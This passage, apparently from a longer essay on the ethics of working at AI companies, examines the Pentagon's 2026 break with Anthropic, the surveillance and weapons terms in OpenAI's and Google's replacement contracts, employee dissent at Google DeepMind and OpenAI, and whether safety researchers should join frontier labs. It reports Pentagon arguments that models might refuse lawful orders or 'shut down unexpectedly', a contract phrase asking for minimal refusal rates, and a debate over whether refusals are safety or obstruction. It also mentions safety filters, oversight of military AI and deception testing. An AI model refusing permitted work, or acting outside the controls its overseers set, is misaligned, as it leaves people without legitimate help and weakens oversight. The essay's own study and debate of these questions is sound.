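The courts haven't reversed any of this. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. But the Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.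 Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree. Anthropic could win and still not get the work back, since nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

The government seemed unable to get one product, Anthropic's Mythos, from anyone else. In April, while the ban was being fought over in court, Anthropic briefed officials on this new model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Senior White House officials also discussed working together on it with Amodei. Within months the government could replace the Claude that analysts used every day, but it went back to the company it had banned for a model that was ahead of everyone else's. The best companies,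 like the best scientists, seem much harder to replace than the merely good ones.

### What the change cost, and whether it worked as well

Nobody has published the price of the replacement contracts, but some of the other disruption is known. Palantir had built parts of Maven with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had to rebuild them around another model. Pentagon developers stood to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. In March an official told Air Force Times that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Microsoft Excel. Some offices were deliberately delaying the switch, and the technology chief of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope that the two sides would reconcile.

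Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Its contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, so most of the claimed loss came from the punishment rather than from the lost work. Any other company considering a refusal would have noticed this. The Pentagon may have both replaced Anthropic and made other companies less likely to refuse.

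Opinions of the replacements differ. In March one contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was saying that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. That may well be true, but he was comparing new models with one that the Pentagon had been trying to get rid of for half a year. Every company's models improve within months, so part of the improvement he described probably came from the replacements being newer.

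An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously gave a less flattering account, saying that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes using Claude at home. The official blamed the government portal, which couldn't build agents or work inside an email inbox, so Claude might have been just as frustrating under the same restrictions.

This evidence does little to settle premise 2, that the replacement will do at least as much harm. If ChatGPT is better at picking targets, the Pentagon now has a more capable system than the old Claude. But if it had kept Claude, it would probably have received a newer version, and nobody has published a comparison of that version with ChatGPT on military tasks.

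### The terms that other companies accepted

According to the strong version of the replaceability argument, Anthropic should have stayed, because any replacement would accept weaker limits. The company could have signed the "all lawful uses" clause and argued its case from inside. Whether its replacements were worse depends on what they agreed to. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and what is known of Google's comes from news reports.

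| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, apart from two bans | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance | No domestic mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | None without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
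| Technical safeguards | Few, so the limits depend on the contract | OpenAI runs its own and keeps the model in the cloud | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

OpenAI claimed stronger protections than Anthropic had ever had. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two "red lines" as Anthropic's and a third against high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The company relies less on the Pentagon's promises than on what it calls a safety stack, the filters and other controls between the model and its users. It also said that its security-cleared engineers would be involved, and that running the model only in the cloud, rather than on a drone or other device, would keep it out of fully autonomous weapons.

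That is a reasonable criticism of Anthropic's approach. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could neither enforce its limits technically nor see how the military used Claude. It therefore had to rely on the military to follow them. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

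But OpenAI's wording was looser. It ruled out independent control of autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren noted in her letter that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. If policy permits a weapon, this clause does not forbid it. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not weaken it. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI disagreed about the policies, saying the department can change them whenever it wants, but he thought the contract did seem to bind the department to current surveillance law. The reliance on cloud computing is not a complete safeguard either, since a program in the cloud can still make automated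 decisions.

The original clause on surveillance drew the most criticism. It barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and Kahn quotes OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, admitting that the company couldn't prevent an agency from buying commercial data. Amodei had been worried about exactly such purchases. On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI added a clause against its system being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The addition also covered deliberate tracking with purchased data. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement before using its services.

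Critics then turned to the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". American agencies have long collected information about Americans while spying on foreigners, and they regard this as lawful and incidental. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official called the new wording a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, didn't believe the contract excluded the NSA. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thought only publishing the contract could settle the matter. OpenAI has said government rules prevent it from doing so.

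The revision still matters to the replaceability argument. Anthropic's refusal had turned an obscure contract clause into front-page news, and OpenAI, its main replacement, had to tighten its own terms within a week. Other pressures included an open letter from OpenAI and Google staff and a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, but both were responses to the same dispute. If Anthropic had refused quietly, OpenAI might have taken the same work under the original wording. In the strong version's calculation, a public refusal can reduce the harm the replacement does, as well as the chance that there will be one.

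The effect didn't last, or at least it didn't spread. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every company, but two months later Google's contract was reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Its restriction on surveillance and autonomous weapons included the phrase about appropriate human oversight, which might apply to either. The contract also gave Google no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", so it isn't clear what the company could do if the military ignored the restriction. Google agreed to change its filters on request, while OpenAI kept control of its own. xAI had also gone further than OpenAI. It had agreed to "all lawful use" for the unclassified portal and removed some of its model's restrictions (Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon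 using ChatGPT*).

The replacements' terms look somewhat worse than Anthropic's. OpenAI may be better in practice if its filters work and its engineers speak up. Google's reported terms have no similar point in their favour.

### The request for a model that rarely refuses

OpenAI's filters would do little if the company had agreed to build a model that rarely refuses requests. In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document that listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables and defined them as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates".

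OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that this was agreed. OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the department removed it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted some version of the same contract amendment that day. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all its text.

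OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be true. The document is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, and its date suggests the Pentagon wanted this from OpenAI three weeks before breaking with Anthropic.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, took the phrase to mean a model with few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that refuses fewer legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. An intelligence analyst who asks about nerve gas needs an answer that a member of the public probably shouldn't get, and Anthropic had made a version of Claude with fewer restrictions for national security users. A low refusal rate becomes dangerous when the model stops refusing things the company has promised to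 prevent, and a single rate for all requests can't show whether that has happened.

The Pentagon can ask a supplier for a model that refuses fewer requests, and it can ask another supplier if the first won't provide one. It has no similar way to change a new engineer's conscience before she starts work.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's limits

The Pentagon objected mainly to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither can dismiss Dario Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Altman, who opposed the designation, said he was "terrified"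 of AI companies behaving as if they were more powerful than the government. Even Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, finds it worrying that corporations are deciding matters that states are obliged to decide.

Michael also had a practical objection. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander wants to call a supplier while missiles are incoming. The judges who upheld the designation took this danger seriously, and wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This could happen without any intent to sabotage, if a model refused a lawful order that its designers hadn't foreseen.

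Parts of this case are strong, since "mass surveillance" has no settled definition and a military that depends on one supplier's reading of it is vulnerable. But the fear of a shutdown applied poorly to Anthropic, which set its limits in contract clauses and could not switch Claude off. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. The court also noted that Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March, just after the formal designation, that "we are very close here".

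Accountability also gives the Pentagon a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sell. A printer who turns down a government leaflet hasn't vetoed it if there are other printers in town. The more easily the Pentagon can replace Anthropic, the less power Anthropic gets from its limits, so Hegseth weakened his own complaint about a veto when he said that he had many other vendors. The complaint would be much more serious if Claude were the only model that could do the job, which was nearly true for a few months in early 2026.

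Anthropic's limits would matter less if Congress settled what the military may do with AI. Amodei complained that the law on surveillance hadn't caught up with AI. In April, Axios judged that Congress was far from passing any such rules, so AI firms and the military are left to fight over the limits contract by contract.

### Which work actually moved

The 90% figure measures how quickly the Pentagon replaced a supplier it had thrown out, so it doesn't prove that refusing harmful work is futile. Anthropic was willing to do nearly all of the work that moved. It had wanted to keep supplying Claude for intelligence, planning and cyber operations, but the government expelled it from those as well.

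The public record doesn't show whether other companies took on the two uses that Anthropic refused. Amodei said that neither had ever been part of Anthropic's contracts and that, as far as he knew, excluding them hadn't held back the military's use of Claude. OpenAI says it has ruled both out, and the Pentagon told OpenAI that it regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal. There may have been no such work to take over, or other companies may be doing it now on classified networks, where outsiders can't see it. Maven is a clearer case of replacement because Google left a project that was already under way, and other companies are known to have continued it.

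The Pentagon also wanted more suppliers regardless of what Anthropic did. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", and the other three large developers had held Pentagon contracts since 2025. Some of the companies named in May would have been on classified networks anyway, alongside Anthropic, so they added to the military's supply of AI as much as they replaced Claude. But a Pentagon technologist told Reuters that the dispute had forced the department to diversify. If so, Anthropic's refusal brought in competitors sooner and made it easier to replace any company that refuses next. Warren was concerned by reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give up its limits.

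An engineer at one of these companies can't infer much from the speed of the change. The Pentagon replaced Claude with existing models made by people who were already employed, so it didn't have to find new engineers to do what an Anthropic engineer had declined to do. OpenAI's agreement did create work much more like Ruth's, because it provides for the company to place engineers with military units, including combatant commands, to help them use its system. Those engineers need security clearances and must be willing to go. If enough of them refused, OpenAI might struggle to deliver what it had promised, but one resignation, Kalinowski's in March, left the agreement in force.

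## Reports from employees who tried to change a company from inside

Some people take a job they think is harmful because they expect to change what the employer does from inside, by arguing, organising or making decisions as members of its staff. Ruth, for example, might talk her managers out of a bad use of the targeting system, while the next candidate would keep quiet. This is the strong version of the replaceability argument, based on influence from inside instead of careful engineering.

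Ruth wouldn't need much influence to offset the harm she adds by taking the job. In the earlier example, where her replacement was as harmful as she was and the replacement rate was 0.8, she added 20 units of harm by accepting. Suppose ten engineers on the project each do 100 units of harm. She makes up for her 20 if she has a 2% chance of getting the whole project cancelled, or a 20% chance of cutting its harm by a tenth, provided that her replacement would have had no chance of doing either. Nobody can measure a 2% chance of changing an executive's mind, so she can nearly always persuade herself that she has one. Accounts from people who have tried are the best available check on that belief, though a poor one.

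### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard analysis of this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty delays their exit and so gives their complaints time to work. Managers also listen more carefully to someone who might leave than to someone who won't, but employees lose this influence once they leave. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, so an organisation loses its best critics when it most needs them.

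OpenAI's staff made an unusually powerful threat in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying that they might move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so they could easily afford to leave. Altman was back within five days. However, the staff weren't objecting to harmful work, and many of them had shares that they were about to sell, so their financial interests didn't conflict with their consciences.

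A company that cares only about money will give in to such a threat if

chance that the objectors leave × cost of losing them > cost of giving in

Replacing an engineer who earns $200,000 a year costs $556,000 by the highest of the German estimates described earlier. If 100 such engineers were certain to leave, the company would lose about $56 million. A Pentagon contract of the kind Google signed can be worth up to $200 million, though the profit would be much smaller, and the cost of 100 resignations might well exceed it. But a company that refused the Pentagon in 2026 also had to fear being punished as Anthropic was.

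An employee can't count herself as replaceable when she adds up the harm she does and as irreplaceable when she estimates her influence. If the company can easily replace Ruth, it loses little when she leaves, so her threat to quit carries little weight. She has some influence if losing her would really hurt the company, but then she is also contributing more to the project.

### Alex Turner's campaign at Google

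Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the first months of 2026 trying to change Google's position on government contracts. His essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner 2026) describes in unusual detail what an employee can try.

Turner started with immigration enforcement. After officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed two people in January, he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved, and he wanted it to stop. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he assumed that its executives had prepared for sit-ins and strikes. He didn't think they would care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few stars who are hard to replace. He thought ten such people might be enough, then decided that Jeff Dean alone might be. Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models,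 had publicly condemned one of the killings.

Turner also saw how a larger group could fall apart. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could offer the more senior members a $15 million bonus to stay. If a few accepted, the rest would lose heart, since none of them knew how committed the others were. This is Ruth and Nadia's assurance game again, except that the employer can change the pay-offs partway through.

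On 9 February Turner messaged Dean, who suggested that he email Pichai, Demis Hassabis (then chief executive of Google DeepMind) and the head of Google Cloud. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch in March. By then the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had become public, and Turner had shifted his attention to the classified contract Google was negotiating. He posted about it in an internal discussion channel and privately asked colleagues who reacted with a heart to sign a petition to Dean. About 250 people signed within a day or two. He also approached well-known academics at a conference in Paris. Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, agreed to seek a statement from the association that ran the conference, and its director promised to poll members. Neither the statement nor the poll appeared.

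In March Turner asked Dean to sign the court brief supporting Anthropic, and Dean did. This may have had more effect than anything else in the campaign. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the signatures from Google added to some Pentagon officials' fear that Google might back out of a deal, as it had with Maven. Turner had recruited 8 of the 18 signers from Google DeepMind, so he can fairly claim some credit. A replacement in his job would probably not have done this recruiting. But any delay the signatures caused lasted at most two months before Google signed the deal.

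Turner had meanwhile used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal, so that Dean would have something specific to ask Pichai for. Under the proposal, Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, or turn bulk data into intelligence on people who were not already under investigation. The military could still use it for missile defence and logistics. A customer that insisted on "all lawful use" would have to show Google the legal memoranda behind its plans, and a neutral auditor would check what the customer did.

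Under Turner's proposal, the chief scientist would appoint seven senior staff to review contracts. Turner tried to make this easy for the company to accept by giving Google Cloud two seats, capping any delay at ten days, and including some clauses for Google to bargain away. Executives could overrule the reviewers, but all the AI staff would learn of it from a yearly report.

At lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Several other senior employees had signalled that they would take a firm stand, but only if Dean did so first. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess the proposal. They referred him to some of their subordinates, who seemed keen but said he wouldn't hear back for months. Turner offered to fly to London to answer questions, but the senior staff stopped replying.

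Managers had assured Turner throughout March that Google would never accept such terms. At the end of April, he learned from a Signal group that it had. He couldn't do any more work and left on 9 June, according to his shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He had no other job and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal. He guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, reasoning that a threat would have won at least one binding restriction. That doesn't follow, since Dean may have threatened to go and found that Pichai was more afraid of the government, or he may have argued hard without threatening anything. There is better evidence that Dean had leverage, because when he did leave in August to found Discovery Loop, Pichai held several meetings to try to keep him and his co-founders.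 Dean said they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Turner added a note to his essay welcoming the departure, but pointed out that no public information connects it with the Pentagon.

### Google's side, and Hassabis's seat at the table

Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, also defended its Pentagon AI contract after employees signed a letter against it (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). Managers told worried staff that it was responsible to offer the military access to Google's commercial models on "industry-standard" terms. Turner answers that these terms became standard partly because Google accepted them.

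He chose not to quote private conversations without permission, so his account leaves out Dean's and Hassabis's side of them. But Hassabis has explained elsewhere why he works from inside Google. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. He later tried to negotiate a more independent legal structure, but Google refused. He told his biographer that he then focused on building trust instead, because "you are now at the table" when a safety issue comes up and can help decide it. In 2025 he co-wrote the announcement that dropped Google's ban on weapons work. He defended the change by saying the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted.

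Turner asks what Hassabis has achieved by having a say in Google's decisions, and notes that the contract contains no binding limit of the kind employees had asked for. The challenge is fair, because few insiders will ever have more authority than the head of the laboratory. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Hassabis may also have thought the contract was right, in which case he didn't fail to influence Google. Similarly, when a worker joins a company hoping to influence it, the people above her may have already heard her argument and disagreed with it.

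When Hassabis handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August, he wrote that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

### Others who left

In July, Turner knew of only one other person who had resigned over the Pentagon deal. In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over it.

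The one Turner knew of was René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, who said that management had lost its moral compass. He served his notice until 31 August and helped hand over his projects, but immediately stopped any AI work that the deal might cover, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. This avoids the problem of a departing worker helping a harmful project continue smoothly. Mayrhofer acknowledged that as a tenured academic he could afford to leave, while many colleagues could not.

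Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, protested publicly while he still worked there. The day after news of the deal broke, he wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of his position and wondered how he was supposed to do his work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In his essay "Trust is not Governance", he argued, much as Turner did, against relying on faith in a company's leaders. He left in October, with the contract still in force.

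Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who worked on electrical grids, resigned in the same month. Her team looked for beneficial uses of AI, and Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that she now calls her part in it "building the nice face of the devil". She began campaigning when she returned from maternity leave. Biddle reports that after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped work for a while by combining sick leave with holiday. Her farewell letter urged colleagues to "stay human". She told Democracy Now! in *Meet AI Engineer Who Resigned from DeepMind* (2026) that talk of AI agents going rogue distracts people from the human choice to integrate these systems without red lines. Google kept its military contracts, but Breese credits her with helping to force the company to reverse course on gagging former staff.

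Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned in March over the company's Pentagon agreement. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) mentions no earlier attempt to change the agreement, though OpenAI signed so quickly that she may have had little chance to make one. OpenAI replied that the agreement offered "a workable path" for responsible national security uses of AI. It revised the surveillance terms so early in March that her resignation is unlikely to have been the main cause.

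Mrinank Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic until February. In his parting letter, he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the organisation, and that he hoped to study poetry. He didn't name a decision he had tried and failed to reverse, so outsiders can't tell whether his leaving changed one. Anthropic did not respond to Gizmodo's questions for its report, *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*.

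Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and put John Schulman, one of its co-founders, in charge of alignment research. Schulman did not fit the strong version of the argument, which assumes a careless replacement, but he left three months later for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined. Leike's departure may have reduced safety work at OpenAI without much loss to the field.

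### Decisions that insiders did change

The best-known success is still Google's 2018 agreement to leave Project Maven. That year, about 1,400 Google employees also signed a letter about Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was developing for China. Google's privacy specialists objected too, and in 2019 the company said it had ended the project. Politicians and human rights groups had also criticized Dragonfly, so employees can't take full credit for ending it.

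In a more recent case, OpenAI revised a contract that Altman had called "sloppy and opportunistic". Beatrice Nolan reports that he apologised for the deal after staff dissent and a customer boycott. Employees probably helped to improve the wording, but the company did not withdraw. An extra restriction on work the employer still does may be the most an insider can realistically hope for. Whether that justifies taking the job depends on how much harm the restriction prevents, and critics of OpenAI's wording think it prevents little.

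Other successes are nearly invisible. When Google left the drone-swarm contest after its ethics review, it officially cited a lack of "resourcing". The public knows about the review only because Bloomberg saw the records. Somebody at Google may have argued effectively against the project and can't tell anyone. In his letter, Sharma listed developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and getting them into production among the things he was proud of. The letter is therefore partly a record of changes he made at Anthropic, though newspapers reported it as a warning from someone who had given up on the company.

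Published accounts of attempts to change a company from inside give a biased picture. Suppose 20 engineers each try to change a decision, and 8 succeed. Those 8 stay in their jobs and keep the company's secrets. Of the 12 who fail, 4 resign and write about it. Readers then see four failures and no successes, although 40% of the attempts worked. These numbers are invented, and the true success rate could easily be 2%. People who resign also have reasons to make their efforts sound thorough and the company sound immovable, because that justifies leaving instead of trying again.

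Accounts of staying are biased in the opposite direction. People who stay keep their salaries and shares, and "I can do more good here" is a much more comfortable explanation than "I'd lose too much money". The comfortable explanation may still be true. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic although he shares Coxon's fears, may be right that the company is trying its best. An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that staff should use "the little leverage that exists" to press for more openness about the contract, a modest aim that is perhaps more credible for that reason.

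### What gives an employee influence

Dean's case suggests that scarce skills and seniority matter most, because his departure would have hurt Google far more than Turner's. But the people with the most leverage are often the least free to use it. As Turner noticed, nobody can remain chief scientist while constantly threatening to quit, so a senior person can threaten it only rarely. Senior people also share responsibility for decisions made over many years, and may have come to agree with most of them.

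Junior staff can make up for their lack of seniority with numbers, but they need a large share of the workforce. About nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter, while the 2026 protest letter at Google, a much bigger company, reached about a thousand signatures. Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that organising had become harder since then. Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and layoffs have weakened workers' bargaining position across the industry. Executives also hope that AI will replace some engineers, so they are less afraid of threats to leave.

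A union could give employees collective bargaining power. Google DeepMind's London staff asked for one partly because of the company's military contracts, and on 12 November two unions applied to a government committee for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official complained that management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". The company said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. By December the staff were preparing to vote, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). If they win, the union would negotiate for about 1,200 people, and its organisers want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. An engineer with that right could refuse to work on a project while keeping her job and her say within the company,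 although Google could still assign the project to someone willing to do it.

Influence also depends on knowing about a decision before it is final. The anonymous researcher said many Google employees didn't know the company was negotiating with the Pentagon. Turner heard about the signature from a private chat group. Objecting is even harder after the signature, because the company can't see what the military does with a model on a classified network, so its engineers will rarely learn of a particular use in time. Turner thinks this removes the kind of warning that led Google to leave the drone contest, where the product's purpose was obvious.

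Finally, an employee has to be able to speak out. Turner avoided journalists throughout his campaign because he wanted to work through the company, which made it easy for the company to keep him waiting. Kirsch criticised the deal publicly and kept his job for months, so speaking out doesn't always lead to dismissal. Former staff may face stricter limits. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after reporters exposed it.

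Ruth has few of these advantages. She would be a new engineer with forty rivals for her post, working on a project she couldn't discuss. But she would know the system in detail. If she found that it often mistook wedding parties for militia convoys, she could document the error rate and send it to someone with the authority to delay deployment. Her managers might listen because they don't want the system to fail, even if they don't care whether she resigns. This works for mistakes, but it won't help if the system does exactly what the customer wants and Ruth thinks the customer is wrong.

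### When the workplace changes the worker

An employee who waits for the right moment to object may find that it never comes. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the White House and the State Department during the Vietnam War, described this in 1968 as the effectiveness trap. Officials with doubts kept quiet on one issue to keep their influence for the next, then kept quiet on that one too. Those who did speak up could also become harmless. When the president's aide Bill Moyers arrived at a meeting, Lyndon Johnson is said to have greeted him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Tolerating a dissenter without acting on his objections can let officials believe they have heard the other side, while he believes he has done his duty. Hirschman took up Thomson's account in his book.

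Some of the AI workers describe something similar. Sharma wrote of pressures to set aside "what matters most" and said he had seen this happen in himself. Turner thinks anyone with influence inside a company comes under pressure from their shares in it, their friendships with colleagues and a self-image tied to their employer. Hassabis sees his own change as maturity. He told his biographer that one has to move "from idealist to realist, but hopefully still with your values". He may be right, since people learn things at work and some youthful principles are worth dropping. But people worn down by the job usually give the same explanation as people who have learned better, and they believe it too.

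A promise made in advance can help tell them apart, but only if it is specific. In 2018 Dean and Hassabis both pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. When Google signed its contract in 2026, Turner thought the pledge obliged them to explain themselves, renounce it or resign. But the pledge was vague enough that someone who wanted to stay could reply that selling a general-purpose model without a firm ban on such weapons isn't the same as supporting them.

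A friend of Turner's recalled offering, when Turner joined Google DeepMind, to consider him "a massive jerk" if he ever did anything selfish for the sake of Google's shares. Ruth could ask a friend to hold her to her resolve in the same way, and give that friend a dated note saying she will resign if the company lets the system choose targets without a person checking each one.

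## Whether safety researchers should work at frontier AI companies

Owen, who tests models for deception, has an easier choice than Ruth in one respect, because the company pays him to prevent harm. If his tests do more good than harm, he can defend taking the job without mentioning who would do it otherwise. But many safety researchers think frontier AI companies are doing something extremely dangerous. They join because they expect the companies to carry on regardless, and they hope their own work will make things go slightly better.

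### What a company can offer

Safety researchers can't test an unreleased model unless the company that built it lets them. A frontier AI company can also offer them more computing power than they would have elsewhere, and colleagues who trained the model. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised August 2024) makes this case for several kinds of work, including research on making models do what people intend, rules for releasing models safely, and security against model theft.

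80,000 Hours adds that these posts can be very hard to fill. That counted against taking Ruth's job, because the military gets less targeting software if her post stays empty. It counts in favour of taking Owen's, because if nobody does, the company probably trains the same model and tests it less.

Owen would also have a voice in what the company does. 80,000 Hours suggests that employees can act as part of an organisation's conscience, but says that wanting to influence its decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. The record at Google supports that advice. Anthropic has more safety-minded staff than most companies, but *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) puts its workforce at more than 5,000, so a newcomer would be one voice among many.

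A safety researcher at a frontier company would also learn a lot. 80,000 Hours thinks that early in a career, skills and contacts can matter more than the work's direct effect, because a junior employee has little effect yet and has decades to use what he learns. This reason is risky because it applies just as well to capabilities jobs. Someone could spend years making models more powerful because he plans to do safety work later. 80,000 Hours is wary of that plan because people can use it to justify unethical actions, though it doesn't say the plan is always wrong.

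### How safety work can add to the danger

The standard example of safety work that sped up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it turned out to make chatbots much easier to sell. 80,000 Hours accepts that the method arguably sped up the whole field, leaving less time to deal with the remaining dangers, but still guesses that much research of this kind reduces risk on balance.

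Opponents of working at these companies think such effects are typical. A test for dangerous abilities gives engineers a score to improve, and a better understanding of how a model works may show them how to train the next one more cheaply. The company decides how to use these results and has strong commercial reasons to use them for its products. On this view, Owen could refuse every capabilities task his manager offers and still help the company build more powerful models.

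Owen's safety research may also make the company look safer than it is. Good safety research helps the company recruit idealistic engineers, and the company can point to it when legislators propose stricter rules. This can happen even if Owen is honest. If he finds a serious flaw and the company fixes it, customers will reasonably trust the model more, but they may also come to trust the next model, which might have flaws that he can't find.

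A researcher who joins a company is unavailable to the governments and nonprofit organisations that test models independently and need people with the same skills. 80,000 Hours recommends working at the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, but notes that government bodies are at a disadvantage in hiring because they can't pay as much. If Owen later wants to move to one of these organisations, his years at the company and any shares he still holds may make his independence look doubtful.

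Finally, Owen may change his mind for bad reasons. One expert 80,000 Hours consulted said that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to believe, or come to believe, that making AI safe will be fairly easy, probably in part because that view suits them and their colleagues share it. The job can also change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles instead.

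### When the good is replaceable too

Engineers who take capabilities jobs may say that they do little harm because someone else would have done the same work. Safety researchers rarely apply this argument to the good they do, though the company may have had just as many applicants for their jobs.

Suppose Owen would do g units of good and h units of harm in a post, and a replacement would do g′ and h′. If r is the replacement rate, then by taking the post he makes the world better by

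(g − h) − r(g′ − h′)

If the replacement would do exactly what Owen does, this becomes (1 − r)(g − h). Being easy to replace then shrinks the good and the harm by the same proportion. Replaceability can turn a harmful job into a good one, or a good one into a harmful one, only if Owen's replacement would act differently from him.

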